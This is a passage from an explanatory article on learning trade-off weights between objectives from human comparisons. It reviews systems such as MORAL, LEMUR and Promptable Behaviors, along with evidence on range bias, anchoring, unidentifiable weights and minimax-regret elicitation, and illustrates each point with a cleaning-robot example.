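Zintgraf and colleagues also asked two traffic experts from the city of Amsterdam to choose one of 75 traffic-control settings for a busy area, based on 11 objectives such as delays and queue lengths for different road users. The experts answered 22 and 20 pairwise questions before they were satisfied, but only 8 and 12 ranking questions. Both preferred ranking, which led them to the same setting, while pairwise questions led them to different ones. With only two experts and no known right answer, the study is better evidence of whether planners find such a tool useful than of how accurate it is.

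*MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) combines demonstrations with comparisons. The agent first learns a separate reward from each group of demonstrations, such as one of helping people and another of cleaning. It can add a reward that the designers wrote for the main task. It then asks which of two behaviours is better, updates its beliefs about the weights on these rewards as in the robot example, and trains on the average of the weights it still considers possible.

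In one simulated task, an agent had to fight a fire in a room with six lost people. The simulated user always preferred to save more people and considered the fire only when the numbers were equal. A large enough weight on rescues reproduced this priority. After 25 comparisons, the agent saved 5.76 people on average and spent about 40 steps fighting the fire. A 2017 method by Paul Christiano and colleagues, which learns a single reward from comparisons, saved 5.62 people but spent only about 12 steps on the fire, even after 1,000 comparisons. The newer system had the advantage of demonstrations and a ready-made reward for firefighting.

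Peschl and colleagues used a second task to test how to choose queries. Their rule selects the pair of recordings whose comparison is hardest to predict. Agents that used it came closer to the simulated user's priorities as the number of queries rose, while agents that asked random questions did worse with 50 queries than with 25. When a tenth of the answers were random, the error rose sharply, but the rule's queries with 30 per cent random answers still did slightly better than random queries with perfect answers. The rule's weakness is that it would rate a comparison of two identical recordings as highly as the best question, because the answer is unpredictable. Information gain would give that comparison a score of zero, because the answer reveals nothing about the user's priorities.

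The system has no separate consistency parameter, so the size of the rewards determines how consistent it assumes the answers to be. Rewards in the hundreds would make a single answer look almost conclusive. To prevent this, Peschl and colleagues divide each learned reward by the total that an agent imitating the corresponding demonstrations would earn.

Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023) separated training from elicitation in *Promptable Behaviors*. For a simulated household robot, they trained one policy that takes as input the weights on five given objectives, including speed, exploration and safety. They then collected demonstrations and comparisons from people for five scenarios, such as searching quietly while a child sleeps, and inferred the weights from these. In some comparisons, people judged two groups of recordings, each group made with one set of weights, because differences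 in style are easier to see between groups than between two single recordings.

Hwang and colleagues scored the inferred weights by their cosine similarity to weights set by experts, where 1 means identical proportions. Fifty comparisons of single recordings gave a similarity of 0.36, and 500 gave 0.90. Twenty-five comparisons between groups of two recordings gave 0.94, although people saw the same 100 recordings as in the 50 single comparisons. One demonstration gave 0.71, and a language model that turned a written instruction into weights gave 0.61.

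Weights can be very similar to the true ones and still imply the wrong exchange rate. For the cleaning robot, weights of 0.5 for rooms, 0.3 for breakages and 0.2 for blocking have a similarity of 0.97 to the owner's weights, but imply 3 rooms per broken object instead of 5. Changing the weights to 0.3 for rooms and 0.5 for breakages gives the same similarity but implies 8.3 rooms per broken object, which would switch the robot to the careful policy.

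Hwang and colleagues also asked people whether the resulting behaviour suited the scenario better than behaviour meant for a different one. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The group comparisons scored 65 per cent, the written instruction 60, the demonstration 56 and the single comparisons 55. The instruction therefore produced more suitable behaviour than the demonstration, even though its weights were further from the experts'.

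### Learning the objectives as well

All these systems need a measure of each objective, from a designer or from demonstrations. Recent work tries to learn these measures from comparisons instead. In *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Mu, Luan and Jia (2025) show a teacher two short stretches of behaviour and a set of weights, and ask which stretch is better under those weights. A neural network learns a list of rewards that fits the answers, and the agent learns one policy that can follow any weights.

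For the cleaning robot, such a question might be, "If one broken object counts as much as 5 cleaned rooms, which of these months was better?" The answer does not depend on the owner's own exchange rate. The system learns what counts as cleaning and damage, but somebody still has to supply the rate when the robot starts work.

The teacher in the experiments was a program that calculated each answer from the true rewards. In every round of questions, it judged each of 300 pairs of behaviours under 10 sets of weights, giving 3,000 answers, far more than an owner would give. Mu and colleagues compared the resulting agent with one trained directly on the true rewards, using three standard test problems, an energy-storage task and a motorway driving task. They measured expected utility, which is the average weighted score over randomly drawn weights, and hypervolume, which is the size of the region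 of outcomes that the agent's policies match or beat.

The agent trained on comparisons roughly matched the agent trained on the true rewards on expected utility in the standard problems, though its hypervolume was lower in one of them. It did better on expected utility in the energy task and on both measures in the driving task. The program calculated the comparisons from the true rewards, so extra information can't explain these better results. Mu and colleagues suggest that learning from relative judgements made training steadier, while the driving agent with the true rewards first became too aggressive and had to recover. Expected utility is an average over all weights, so it doesn't show how well the agent would serve one owner with particular weights.

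Different people may be best placed to judge different objectives. An office manager can tell whether a room is clean, but the staff know which damaged belongings mattered. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) therefore learns a separate reward from each teacher's comparisons and treats satisfying each teacher as an objective. The agent then trains six policies that balance the teachers differently. It doesn't learn what the balance should be, so the user chooses a policy at the end, much as the robot's owner can choose between careful, moderate and fast.

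In the main experiments, the teachers were again programs, with opposed preferences such as fast running and low energy use. Adikari and colleagues tested agents on four simulated tasks and measured how well the learned policies satisfied each teacher's true preferences. Their agent came closest to the performance of one trained on the true rewards. Agents that pooled all the answers into one reward, or averaged the teachers' rewards, made little progress.

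Part of this gap comes from the scoring. For each teacher, Adikari and colleagues counted the best result from any policy in the set. A set of six can contain one policy for each teacher, but a single-policy agent has to satisfy both teachers with the same policy. The comparison with Mu and colleagues' method is fairer, because Adikari and colleagues gave that method six policies too. The newer system had a much larger hypervolume on a hopping robot, 3.67 million against 2.27 million. On the other three tasks, the difference between the two systems was within the normal variation between runs.

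By default, each simulated teacher answered 3,900 queries about a running robot. The agent learned adequate policies from only 260 answers, and performed reasonably well when the experimenters reversed 15 per cent of the answers. Adikari and colleagues then acted as teachers themselves. One judged recordings by speed and the other by calm, low-effort movement, and each answered 200 queries in under half an hour. The system produced a running style between the long strides that suited one teacher and the low crouch that suited the other. This shows that a person can give enough answers for a simple task, but both teachers knew the system well and followed written instructions.

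### When people decline to choose

A teacher who finds two behaviours hard to compare normally has to pick one or call them equal. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, add a fourth answer, that the two cannot be compared. The system is given the number of objectives, but not the objectives themselves or their weights, and has to learn a list of rewards from the answers.

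In an extension of the logistic model, a clear preference becomes more likely as the total difference in value grows, and the answer "cannot be compared" becomes more likely as the objectives disagree more. Suppose the robot's owner compares a careful cleaning policy with a fast one. The careful policy cleans 10 fewer rooms but breaks 3 fewer objects, which are worth 15 rooms to the owner, so it is better by 5 rooms in total. A policy that cleaned 2.5 more rooms than another and broke half an object less would also be better by 5 rooms, but with no conflict between the objectives. The owner is more likely to answer "cannot be compared" in the first case. An agent that discarded this answer as a mistake would lose evidence that the two objectives conflict.

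Drago and colleagues cite experiments in which people put off decisions more often when the options conflicted, and chose more consistently when they were allowed to do so. But letting people put off a decision makes learning harder. The usual search for the best-fitting rewards can settle on a poor solution, and collecting more answers may not fix this. For two objectives, the paper gives a procedure that avoids the problem. The work is mainly mathematical, with a small simulated example and no human teachers.

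The systems differ most in where the exchange rate comes from:

| System | Objectives | Exchange rate | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zintgraf and colleagues | Given | Learned from comparisons, rankings or clusters | Simulated users, online participants, two traffic experts |
| Peschl and colleagues | Learned from demonstrations, plus one given | Learned from comparisons | Simulated users |
| Hwang and colleagues | Given | Learned from comparisons, demonstrations or instructions | People following scenarios |
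| Tung and colleagues | Given | Learned from comparisons | Simulated users, people with assigned preferences |
| Mu and colleagues | Learned | Stated in each question | Simulated users |
| Adikari and colleagues | Learned, one per teacher | Left to the final choice of policy | Simulated users, the researchers |
| Drago and colleagues | Learned | Left to the final choice of policy | Simulated users, in a small example |

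The systems that learn the most about objectives learn the least about how people trade them off. In these tests, only the two traffic experts expressed their own preferences. The other human participants followed a description, a scenario or an instruction, so the results provide little evidence of how well the systems work for someone still unsure of the trade-off.

### When comparisons cannot identify the weights

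Some weights remain unknown however many questions the agent asks. For example, the careful, moderate and fast policies block people equally often, so choices between them give no information about the weight on blocking. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (Cherukuri and Lala, 2025) gives the general condition for learning the weights when the outcomes are given and choices follow a logistic model. The differences between the options must span all the objectives, so no objective can stay constant or always change in a fixed proportion to the others.

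Suppose that, in every pair of behaviours the robot shows, each extra broken object comes with 5 extra blockings. The owner would give up 5 rooms to avoid the breakage and 2.5 to avoid the blockings, so the robot can learn only the combined value of 7.5 rooms from the owner's choices. An owner who would give up 7.5 rooms to avoid the breakage and doesn't mind blocking would make the same choices. To learn the two values separately, the robot has to show a pair that differs in only one of the side effects, or in both but in a different proportion.

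When the condition holds, the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to the number of objectives divided by the square of the acceptable error. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many comparisons. Cherukuri and Lala also prove that no method can improve on this growth rate in the worst case. Their result does not give the number of comparisons needed for a particular robot, and they ran no experiments.

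Perfectly consistent answers can also leave the exact rate unknown. An owner with a rate of 5 always picks careful over fast and moderate over careful, which puts the rate between 3.33 and 6. Repeating those questions will never narrow the range. The moderate policy is best throughout that range, so the uncertainty does no harm until the robot learns a new policy that cleans 54 rooms and breaks 1.5 objects a month. That policy beats the moderate one only at rates above 4. Asking the owner to compare the two would show which side of 4 the rate is on, and Tung and colleagues' imagined surroundings can supply this kind of question.

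Inconsistent answers can provide the missing information if they follow the logistic model. If β is 0.2 and an owner picks careful over fast 73 per cent of the time when asked repeatedly, the owner must value careful at 5 rooms more than fast, which implies an exchange rate of 5. This method requires knowing β or estimating it from other pairs. The owner must also judge the question afresh each time, because someone who remembers their first answer and repeats it would look far more certain than they are.

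The size of the weights and the consistency parameter β are also hard to tell apart, because doubling every weight and halving β leaves all the predicted choices the same. Tung and colleagues deal with this by limiting the overall size of the weights. Exchange rates are unaffected because they are ratios between weights.

The problem is more serious when a side effect has no objective of its own. In one of Peschl and colleagues' tasks, an agent delivered packages, helped people and cleaned tiles in a space full of vases. One group of demonstrations showed helping and the other showed cleaning. Both avoided the vases, but there was no separate reward for doing so. The agent tended to break more vases when the user gave deliveries more weight. A user who wanted both deliveries and intact vases had no separate weight to raise for the vases.

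The same arrangement protected the vases from a hostile user. When Peschl and colleagues trained an agent on the two demonstrated rewards alone and always chose the behaviour that broke more vases, the agent still learned to break fewer, because every available combination of rewards favoured avoiding them. Whether users want more care or less, they can only use comparisons to choose among the trade-offs that the designers have made available.

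When the system has to learn the objectives too, it may be unable to identify them even from unlimited answers. Drago and colleagues prove that, in their model, answers depend only on the total difference in value and on how far the objectives disagree. With two objectives, the answers are enough to recover both, except for which is which and how strongly they conflict. With three or more, infinitely many lists of rewards predict the same answers.

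For example, the careful behaviour differs from the fast one by −10 rooms' worth of cleaning, +15 of avoided breakages and 0 of blocking. Another list of rewards could put the differences at +13.3, −11.7 and +3.3. Both sets of differences add up to 5 and have the same spread, and the second list can match the first in this way for every other pair of behaviours. The agent could still find the policy with the highest total value. But if its owner later asked for more weight on breakages, the agent might change the weight on a reward that no person would recognise as breakages.

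Mu and colleagues remove this ambiguity by stating the weights in each question, but teachers must then apply numerical weights that they may not understand. If a robot's designers can count rooms, breakages and blockings directly, it is simpler to supply those measures and use the owner's comparisons only to learn the exchange rates between them.

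## Whether comparing behaviour avoids the known biases

Comparison queries seem to offer a way round the errors people make with weights, because the owner only has to say which of two months of cleaning was better. The argument for this hope has two premises:

- Range insensitivity, splitting bias and similar errors arise only when people state weights.
- Comparison queries do not ask people to state weights.

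If both are true, the weights an agent learns from comparisons are free of those errors.

Most systems that use comparison queries don't put weights in the question, although Mu and colleagues do. But someone still has to choose which behaviours to show and how to describe them. A monthly summary that lists staff belongings and office equipment separately presents breakages twice, just as a weighting form would. A video has no such list, but the owner may not notice a broken cup in it.

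Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt found less splitting bias when they inferred weights from people's judgements of whole options, much as a learning agent does, than when people stated the weights themselves. Von Nitzsch and Weber found less range insensitivity with the same approach. Neither bias disappeared, so the errors don't arise only when people state weights. Comparisons might still reduce the errors enough to be worth using, provided they don't introduce others.

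### How the range affects choices

An experiment in *Measuring value tradeoffs* (Baron, 2000) supports this weaker claim. People considered purchases that differed in price and travel time. Each screen began with two purchases that set a wide or narrow range, followed by two test purchases. When people rated purchases one at a time on a 9-point scale, they favoured the cheaper test purchase by 0.30 points if the range of prices was narrow, but the quicker one by 0.34 points if it was wide. When they compared the purchases in pairs, the range had no significant effect. Baron suggests that people who rate a very cheap item highly feel obliged to give the next item a lower rating, while people comparing a pair can ignore the rest of the screen.

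These purchases differed on only two objectives. Bondi, Csaba and colleagues (2025), in *Range Effects in Economic Choice*, tested what happens with more. They asked 1,603 people to rank four work contracts, and a tenth of them then had to complete one for pay. Two of the contracts were the same for everyone: £2.20 for 9 counting tasks, or £2.70 for 12. The other two widened the range of pay for some people and the range of work for others. Which range was widened made almost no difference, as 47.3 per cent preferred the 9-task contract when it was pay and 48.1 per cent when it was work.

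The result changed when the contracts included two more kinds of work. Then 30.5 per cent of people chose the lighter contract when pay had the wide range, and 43.4 per cent chose it when counting tasks did. In another experiment, Bondi and colleagues returned to two objectives but offered a bonus for answering within 30 seconds, and the corresponding figures were 49.6 and 59.1 per cent. People who had more to consider, or less time, apparently concentrated on whatever varied most.

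This is the opposite of range insensitivity, which makes an owner give up fewer rooms per object when the range of breakages widens. An owner who behaved like Bondi and colleagues' participants would give up more rooms per object, so adding the clumsy policy to the list would make the robot too cautious instead of too careless.

Other choice experiments found effects in the same direction as range insensitivity. *Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice* (Somerville, 2022) found that people bought more when price increases widened the range of prices. The average participant would pay about 17 per cent more after the experimenter added an option that should have made no difference. If an owner's exchange rate changed by the same proportion, it would move from 5 rooms per object to about 4.3 or 5.9, and the moderate policy would still win. An earlier experiment by Bushong, Rabin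 and Schwartzstein, which used work contracts much like Bondi and colleagues' simpler ones, also found that people gave less weight to the objective with the wider range, with an effect of about 10 percentage points.

Bondi and colleagues tried to explain these conflicting results by the complexity of the choice. They expected a wide range to reduce an attribute's weight in simple choices and increase it in complex ones. They found the increase in complex choices but no effect in simple ones. A designer therefore can't predict whether a wide range will make the owner of a robot with three objectives give an objective more weight or less, and can't correct for the effect in advance.

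Other features of the list matter besides range. Daviet and Webb (2019), in *A Test of Attribute Normalization vis a Double Decoy Effect*, added an option that left the range of every objective unchanged. The proportions in which people chose between the original options still shifted, which wouldn't happen if only ranges mattered. Absolute size can matter as well. Baron describes a classic problem in which most people would drive 20 minutes to save $5 on a $15 calculator, but very few would to save $5 on a $125 jacket. Similarly, an owner might give up 5 rooms to cut breakages from 2 to 1 but not from 12 to 11.

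Choices can also favour whichever objective is most prominent, as they did with the road-safety programmes. In *Utility invariance despite labile preferences*, Mellers, Weber and colleagues found a similar pattern with flats, where the objective people judged more important affected choices more than ratings. On this point, comparisons may be worse than the procedures they replace, because the robot would treat the extra weight as a real preference.

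If people's underlying values stay the same across tasks, as Mellers and colleagues argue, an agent could in principle infer those values from people's choices. But it would also need answers to other kinds of questions, because it cannot tell from choices alone how much weight the act of choosing has added.

### What happens when the agent shows its current policy first

The starting point of a series of choices can also affect the final choice. In *The effects of anchoring in interactive multiple criteria decision making solution methods*, Buchanan and Corner (1997) asked people to solve a production-scheduling problem with three objectives, using two computer-based methods. The Zionts and Wallenius method starts from one solution and offers directions for improving it. The user keeps choosing directions until none is attractive. The other method, free search, lets the user explore the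 possible solutions without a fixed starting point.

The starting solution significantly affected the outcome of the Zionts and Wallenius method, which shows that bias can arise even when people don't state weights. It had no significant effect in free search, but a small effect could have gone undetected.

An agent that shows its current policy and then offers alternatives works much like the Zionts and Wallenius method. Suppose the robot's owner, whose rate is 5, will switch from the policy on the screen only to one that is better by at least 2 rooms. The careful, moderate and fast policies are worth 45, 46 and 40 rooms. If the robot starts with the careful policy, the owner keeps it, because the moderate one is better by only 1 room. The owner also keeps the moderate policy if the robot starts with that. If the robot starts with the fast policy, the owner ends up with whichever of the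 other two it offers first.

The robot would also misinterpret the owner's decision to keep the careful policy as evidence of a rate above 6, when the owner was merely reluctant to switch. Whoever chooses the factory setting would then partly determine the trade-off the robot learns. The same could happen in Zintgraf and colleagues' pairwise questions, where the user compares each new outcome with their favourite so far.

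Changing how the agent asks is likely to work better than warning people about the starting point. Sun and colleagues report that warnings and rewards for accuracy have often done little to reduce anchoring, while changing the structure of a task has worked more consistently. In their earlier study of value functions, removing the starting point reduced the bias, and so did adding an opposite one. The cleaning robot could show all three policies at once, in random order and without marking the current one. An agent with hundreds of policies could start from a different one in each session and check whether the owner settles on the same policy each time.

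### Why more answers do not correct a systematic error

Random errors tend to cancel as answers accumulate, but systematic errors do not, because they all push in the same direction. An agent that relies on the logistic choice model, which allows only for random error, will treat a consistent bias as a real preference.

Suppose the owner's real rate is 5 rooms per object, but the owner judges every difference against the range of behaviours the robot has shown. The robot's queries include the clumsy policy, so breakages range up to 12. The owner still treats the full range of breakages as equal to the full range of rooms, and so chooses as if an object were worth 1.67 rooms. With a β of 0.2 per room, this owner picks fast over careful 73 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for an owner with only random error.

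If the robot repeatedly asks about careful and fast, and the owner judges the question afresh each time, about 95 per cent of its estimates will fall within these ranges:

| Number of answers | Rooms per object, random error only | Rooms per object, choices scaled to the range |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.5 to 6.5 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| 100 | 4.3 to 5.7 | 0.9 to 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 4.8 to 5.2 | 1.4 to 1.9 |

After 25 answers from the biased owner, the robot would still be unsure whether the rate was above or below 2, and so whether to choose the moderate policy or the fast one. After 1,000 answers, it would be almost certain that the fast policy was right, and would have lost the doubt that might have led it to ask a different kind of question.

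Asking more people doesn't help if they all see the same options. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes a related argument about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. When raters work in similar conditions, their judgements can shift in the same direction, and a model trained on them is likely to learn the shift. The paper cites evidence from other kinds of machine learning that larger datasets do not reliably stop a model from amplifying a bias.

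Even random error cancels out fully only if the agent assumes the right amount of it. An owner with a rate of 5 who clicked at random 30 per cent of the time would pick the careful policy over the fast one in about 66 per cent of answers. If the robot still assumed a β of 0.2, it would settle on a rate of about 4.5, however many answers it collected. The wrong estimate is harmless here because the moderate policy is best at both rates.

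*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) shows that, under certain conditions, a small error in the model of how people choose leads to only a small error in what the agent learns, so the agent's model of its owner doesn't have to be perfect. The paper tests this with simulated biases and data from real people. But the error in the robot example is not small, because the biased owner gives up only a third as many rooms as they really would.

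### Trusting some answers less than others

One proposed remedy is to give each answer its own consistency parameter. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, have a language model estimate the probability, D, that a bias influenced the answer. They then set

β = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(θ − D)))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and s sets how sharply it falls. An answer that looks sound gets a β near 1, and one that looks biased gets a β near 0, so it has little influence on training. The language model judges the answer that the person chose, so a sound answer to a misleading question still counts.

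Horter and colleagues tested this on questions designed to provoke known biases. In one example, many people say that a woman called Linda is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. The researchers simulated the human feedback, with three biased preferences for every correct one. Before training, a language model chose the correct answer 42.4 per cent of the time on the larger set of questions. Training on this feedback with a fixed β reduced that to about 1.7 per cent, whereas training with a separate β for each answer increased it to 67.6 per cent.

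The method works only where the judging model can recognise the bias. It improved on a fixed β by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 kinds of bias that the model identified with more than 85 per cent accuracy, but by at most 1 point for four kinds where the model did little better than guessing.

An owner's trade-offs are likely to be among the hard cases because, unlike the test questions, they have no known correct answer to check against. Someone who thinks Linda is more likely to be both things has made a visible mistake, but an owner who picks fast over careful may simply value an object at less than 3.33 clean rooms. A judge would see the same choice whether it came from a bias or from that preference. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule what people say risks paternalism, and they defend it only for errors that psychologists have studied for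 a long time.

Lowering β also makes an answer count for less without reversing it. This helps when only some of the answers are biased, but not when they all share the same bias. If the robot halved β for every answer from the biased owner, its estimate would fall from 1.67 rooms per object to 0, because the owner would still pick fast 73 per cent of the time, and someone who chooses less consistently would have to care even less about breakages to pick fast that often.

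### Using response times

Another proposal uses how long people take to answer. *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that people choose quickly when one option is much better and slowly when the two are close. Response times therefore add information even when someone always gives the same answer. An owner who always picks careful over fast has a rate above 3.33, but that rate is probably closer to 3.33 if they take 40 seconds each time than if they take 2 seconds.

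In their experiment, 30 students each made 30 choices between mobile phone contracts that differed on six objectives, while an eye tracker recorded how long they looked at each objective. The best version of the model used both response times and gaze, and correctly predicted about 82 per cent of choices left out of its training data, about 11 per cent better than a model that used only the choices.

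The improvement shows that response times help predict what a person will choose, but it doesn't show that they remove bias. The students made the training and test choices under the same conditions, so any effect of the range or of a prominent objective would be present in both, and a model that learned the bias well would score higher. A quick answer also doesn't always mean a strong preference. Jiang and colleagues note that some fast answers may have been rushed. Bondi and colleagues found that the range affected people more when they were in a hurry, so an agent that treats speed as a sign of a large difference in value could give extra weight to the most distorted answers.

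### Modelling the bias and finding reliable answers

Unlike a judge who sees only the answers, a robot knows which behaviours it has shown, so its designers could include the range of those behaviours in the choice model and estimate how much it affects the owner's choices. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) took this approach to other systematic errors. Its algorithm attributes surprising choices to false beliefs or strong temptations instead of random mistakes, and its inferences resembled those of people who saw the same choices.

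To estimate the effect of the range, the robot would have to vary it. It might find that the owner's rate is 5 when breakages range up to 4, and 1.67 when they range up to 12. This would show that the range matters, but not which rate the owner would endorse. *CleanRM* (2026) deals with a similar problem in feedback such as clicks and likes. Designers generally can't work out error rates from unreliable feedback alone, so its method assumes that they also have a few reliable answers.

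The most reliable exchange rate may be the one an owner gives after seeing that their earlier answers conflict. Baron tested this with 63 people who compared the side effects of medical treatments. One of their answers should have been half of another, because it concerned half the probability or half the duration of the same condition. The average ratio was 0.526. When people's answers were inconsistent, a computer made them change some of the numbers but let them choose which, and the ratio fell to 0.505. People therefore tended to change the answers that needed correcting. However, the initial error was small, and a trade-off between rooms and breakages has no known ratio to check against.

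Just asking owners to confirm their choices would be a poor substitute. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) cites experiments in which people chose between two faces and the experimenters secretly swapped the chosen face for the other. People noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, and confidently explained choices they had never made. An owner shown the wrong recording might defend it just as readily. A few careful interviews would probably be more useful than thousands of quick confirmations. In each interview, the owner would see that their answers imply both 5 and 1.67 rooms per object, and would have to reconcile the two figures.

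### A direct test

No published experiment appears to test whether the range or splitting of objectives changes the weights that an agent learns from people's comparisons. The nearest studies do not use people's own preferences. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) generates imagined behaviours by drawing each measure from a set range, which would be easy to vary, but in its tests a program answers the queries with synthetic preferences. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) lets the value of a measure depend on the situation, and its simulated people follow the logistic model. Simulated people show a range effect only if someone programs it in. Tung and colleagues used human participants, but assigned them preferences and scored the system against preset weights.

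A decisive experiment would use people with a real stake in the outcome, such as office staff whose building a robot cleans. All participants would answer the same 25 test comparisons, with breakages between 0 and 4 a month. They would also answer 25 other comparisons, mixed in with these, in which breakages would stay within the same range for half the participants and go up to 12 for the other half. Within each half, some participants would see breakages as one line in the summary and others as two. Separate groups would give swing weights for the same ranges and lists.

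The researchers would fit the logistic model only to the test comparisons, estimate β for each person, and convert the results to rooms per object. Suppose the average rate is 5 when breakages stay between 0 and 4. The possible explanations make different predictions for the wider range:

| How people choose | Average rooms per object when other comparisons go up to 12 breakages |
|---|---|
| They judge the amounts alone | 5 |
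| They scale differences fully to the range | 1.67 |
| They give extra weight to whatever varies most | Above 5 |

The halfway model of stated weights predicts that the rate will rise from 5 to 6.9 when breakages are split across two lines. If comparisons avoid the splitting bias, the rate should stay at 5.

The experiment need not be large. If about two-thirds of people have rates within a factor of two of the average, 100 people in each of two groups would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 5 to 3.8, which is a quarter of the full effect on a logarithmic scale. The researchers should repeat it with six objectives and with a time limit, because Bondi and colleagues found range effects only under conditions like these.

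If the swing weights implied different rates for the two ranges and the comparisons did not, designers would have good reason to prefer comparisons. If both changed by the same amount, comparisons would offer no protection against the bias. The researchers should also have the robot choose a policy using each set of learned weights, to see whether the change affects its behaviour. A fall from 5 to 3.8 would leave the moderate policy in place, while a fall to 1.67 would lead the robot to break four objects a month.

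## Choosing and asking when the weights remain uncertain

Until someone runs that experiment, designers will often get two exchange rates from the same owner with no sure way to tell which is better. The robot's owner might imply 1.67 rooms per object when giving weights and 5 when answering a trade-off question. The robot can keep every rate from 1.67 to 5 instead of averaging the two, which would hide the disagreement. It can then look for a policy that does well across that range and ask more only if the answer could matter.

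### Intervals and sets of weights

Decision analysts call this approach preference programming. In *Preference Programming*, Salo and Hämäläinen review methods that accept incomplete answers, recommend options from them, and let people refine their answers step by step. An owner might say that ending all 4 breakages is worth at least a third as much as going from 40 rooms to 60, and at most equally as much. The ratio of the two weights is then between 1/3 and 1, and the exchange rate is between 1.67 and 5 rooms per breakage.

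With more objectives, each answer rules out some combinations of weights. Suppose the owner adds that ending all blockings is worth between a quarter and a half as much as the 20 extra rooms. Infinitely many sets of weights fit both answers, but they form a region with four corners. Because a policy's score is a weighted sum, the difference between two policies' scores is always largest at one corner and smallest at another, so a computer can find both extremes by checking only four sets of weights.

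The owner can rule out some policies without answering more questions. At a rate of k, the moderate policy beats the careful one by 6 − k rooms, which is at least 1 room for any k between 1.67 and 5. The owner can therefore reject the careful policy without settling on a rate. The fast policy remains an option because it beats the moderate one at rates below 2.

Intervals can also represent disagreement within a group, such as when an owner would give up 2 rooms per object and staff would give up 5. Pöyhönen describes an experiment in which groups evaluated traffic plans for the Helsinki area and narrowed their intervals together. The method helped structure the discussion, and the choice between two procedures for guiding the group made no clear difference.

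*Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs* (Sahlin, Troffaes and Edsman, 2021) applies intervals to a real decision. In November 2012, marmorkrebs, an invasive crayfish that reproduces by cloning, turned up in Sweden. Managers considered six responses, from doing nothing to poisoning the water. The objectives concerned harm to wildlife, how long it would last, feasibility and cost.

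Sahlin and colleagues had their expert compare small departures from a realistic outcome and answer in intervals. Ordinary swing weighting would have required the expert to judge outcomes that were terrible in every respect but one, which they thought too unnatural to judge. The answers implied that a one-step increase in harm to wildlife was 35 to 60 per cent as bad as a two-step fall in feasibility, while a two-step rise in cost was only 4 to 10 per cent as bad as that fall.

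The analysis ruled out an option only if its best possible score was below another option's worst. This eliminated poisoning the water and raising its pH. The test is lenient because it compares options under different assumptions. For example, it would keep the robot's careful policy, which is worth 48.3 rooms at best, because the moderate policy is worth only 46 at worst. When Sahlin and colleagues held constant the prior chance that crayfish were still there and the chance of detecting them, dredging was ruled out too. That left trapping, draining the water to remove the crayfish by hand, and doing nothing, which is what the managers had done.

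Rough answers were enough to halve the list but not to identify the best option. Part of the remaining uncertainty was about whether each method would work, which questions about values could not settle. The case also rests on one expert, a co-author who answered only the minimum number of questions, so contradictions between answers could not be detected. Sahlin and colleagues recommend having a facilitator present, because the questions were hard for someone new to them.

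### Minimax regret

When several policies remain, the robot still has to choose one. A policy's regret at a given exchange rate is the value of the best policy at that rate minus its own value. The minimax regret rule selects the policy whose largest regret, over all the rates still thought possible, is smallest.

| Policy | Value at 1.67 rooms per object | Value at 5 | Greatest regret in rooms |
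|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 48.3 | 45 | 53.3 − 48.3 = 5 |
| Moderate | 52.7 | 46 | 53.3 − 52.7 = 0.67 |
| Fast | 53.3 | 40 | 46 − 40 = 6 |

The robot therefore chooses the moderate policy. Wherever the owner's real rate falls within the range, no other policy could be better by more than two-thirds of a room a night, so even a perfect answer to another question could gain no more than that.

Maximin, a more familiar cautious rule, picks the policy with the best worst-case value. It gives the same result here, but not if the rate could be anywhere from 1 to 7. The careful policy is then worth at least 43 rooms and the moderate one at least 42, so maximin picks the careful policy. But if the rate were 1, the careful policy would be 7 rooms worse than the best policy, whereas the moderate one is never more than 2 rooms worse. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation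 for Markov Decision Processes*, prefer regret because it penalises a policy only when a better one was available.

A weakness of minimax regret is that its answer can depend on the unit. Over the range from 1 to 7, the moderate policy has the smallest maximum regret when regret is measured in rooms. To measure regret in broken objects, designers divide each loss by the exchange rate at which it occurs. The maximum regret is then 2 objects for moderate and 1.57 for fast, so the robot switches to fast. Over the narrower range from 1.67 to 5, the moderate policy has the smallest maximum regret in both units. Designers should check both units and treat a disagreement as a sign that the range is still too wide.

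### Questions that could change the policy

Regan and Boutilier also use regret to decide what to ask. Their agent starts with only an upper and a lower bound on the reward for each action in each situation. It asks whether one of these rewards is at least the midpoint of its bounds, so either answer halves the interval. To pick the reward, it multiplies the width of each interval by how often the action occurs in that situation, either under the current policy or under the rival policy that could beat it by the most. It asks about the reward with the largest product and ignores rewards that affect neither policy.

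They tested this on 20 randomly generated problems with 50 unknown rewards each. On average, the agent needed fewer than 100 questions to find a policy that was certain to be optimal, and fewer than 50 to find a nearly optimal one. It did so while leaving the intervals at 68 per cent of their original total length. An agent that always halved the widest interval cut the total to 16 per cent but reduced regret more slowly. In a simulated computing centre with 900 combinations of situation and action, regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered about 12 per cent of the combinations.

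An agent can therefore choose well while knowing little about most of what its owner wants. The size of the saving is less certain, because a program that knew the true rewards answered the questions without error.

Mistakes by real people are a serious problem for this approach. *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization with Active Learning* (2025) points out that contradictory answers can leave no weights in the set. Bourdache, Perny and Spanjaard (2020), in *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization*, add that a person cannot take back a wrong answer. They give each set of weights a probability, update it after each answer, and average the regret instead of taking its maximum. The agent asks the user to compare the current best option with its strongest challenger, and stops when the regret falls below a chosen share of its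 starting value.

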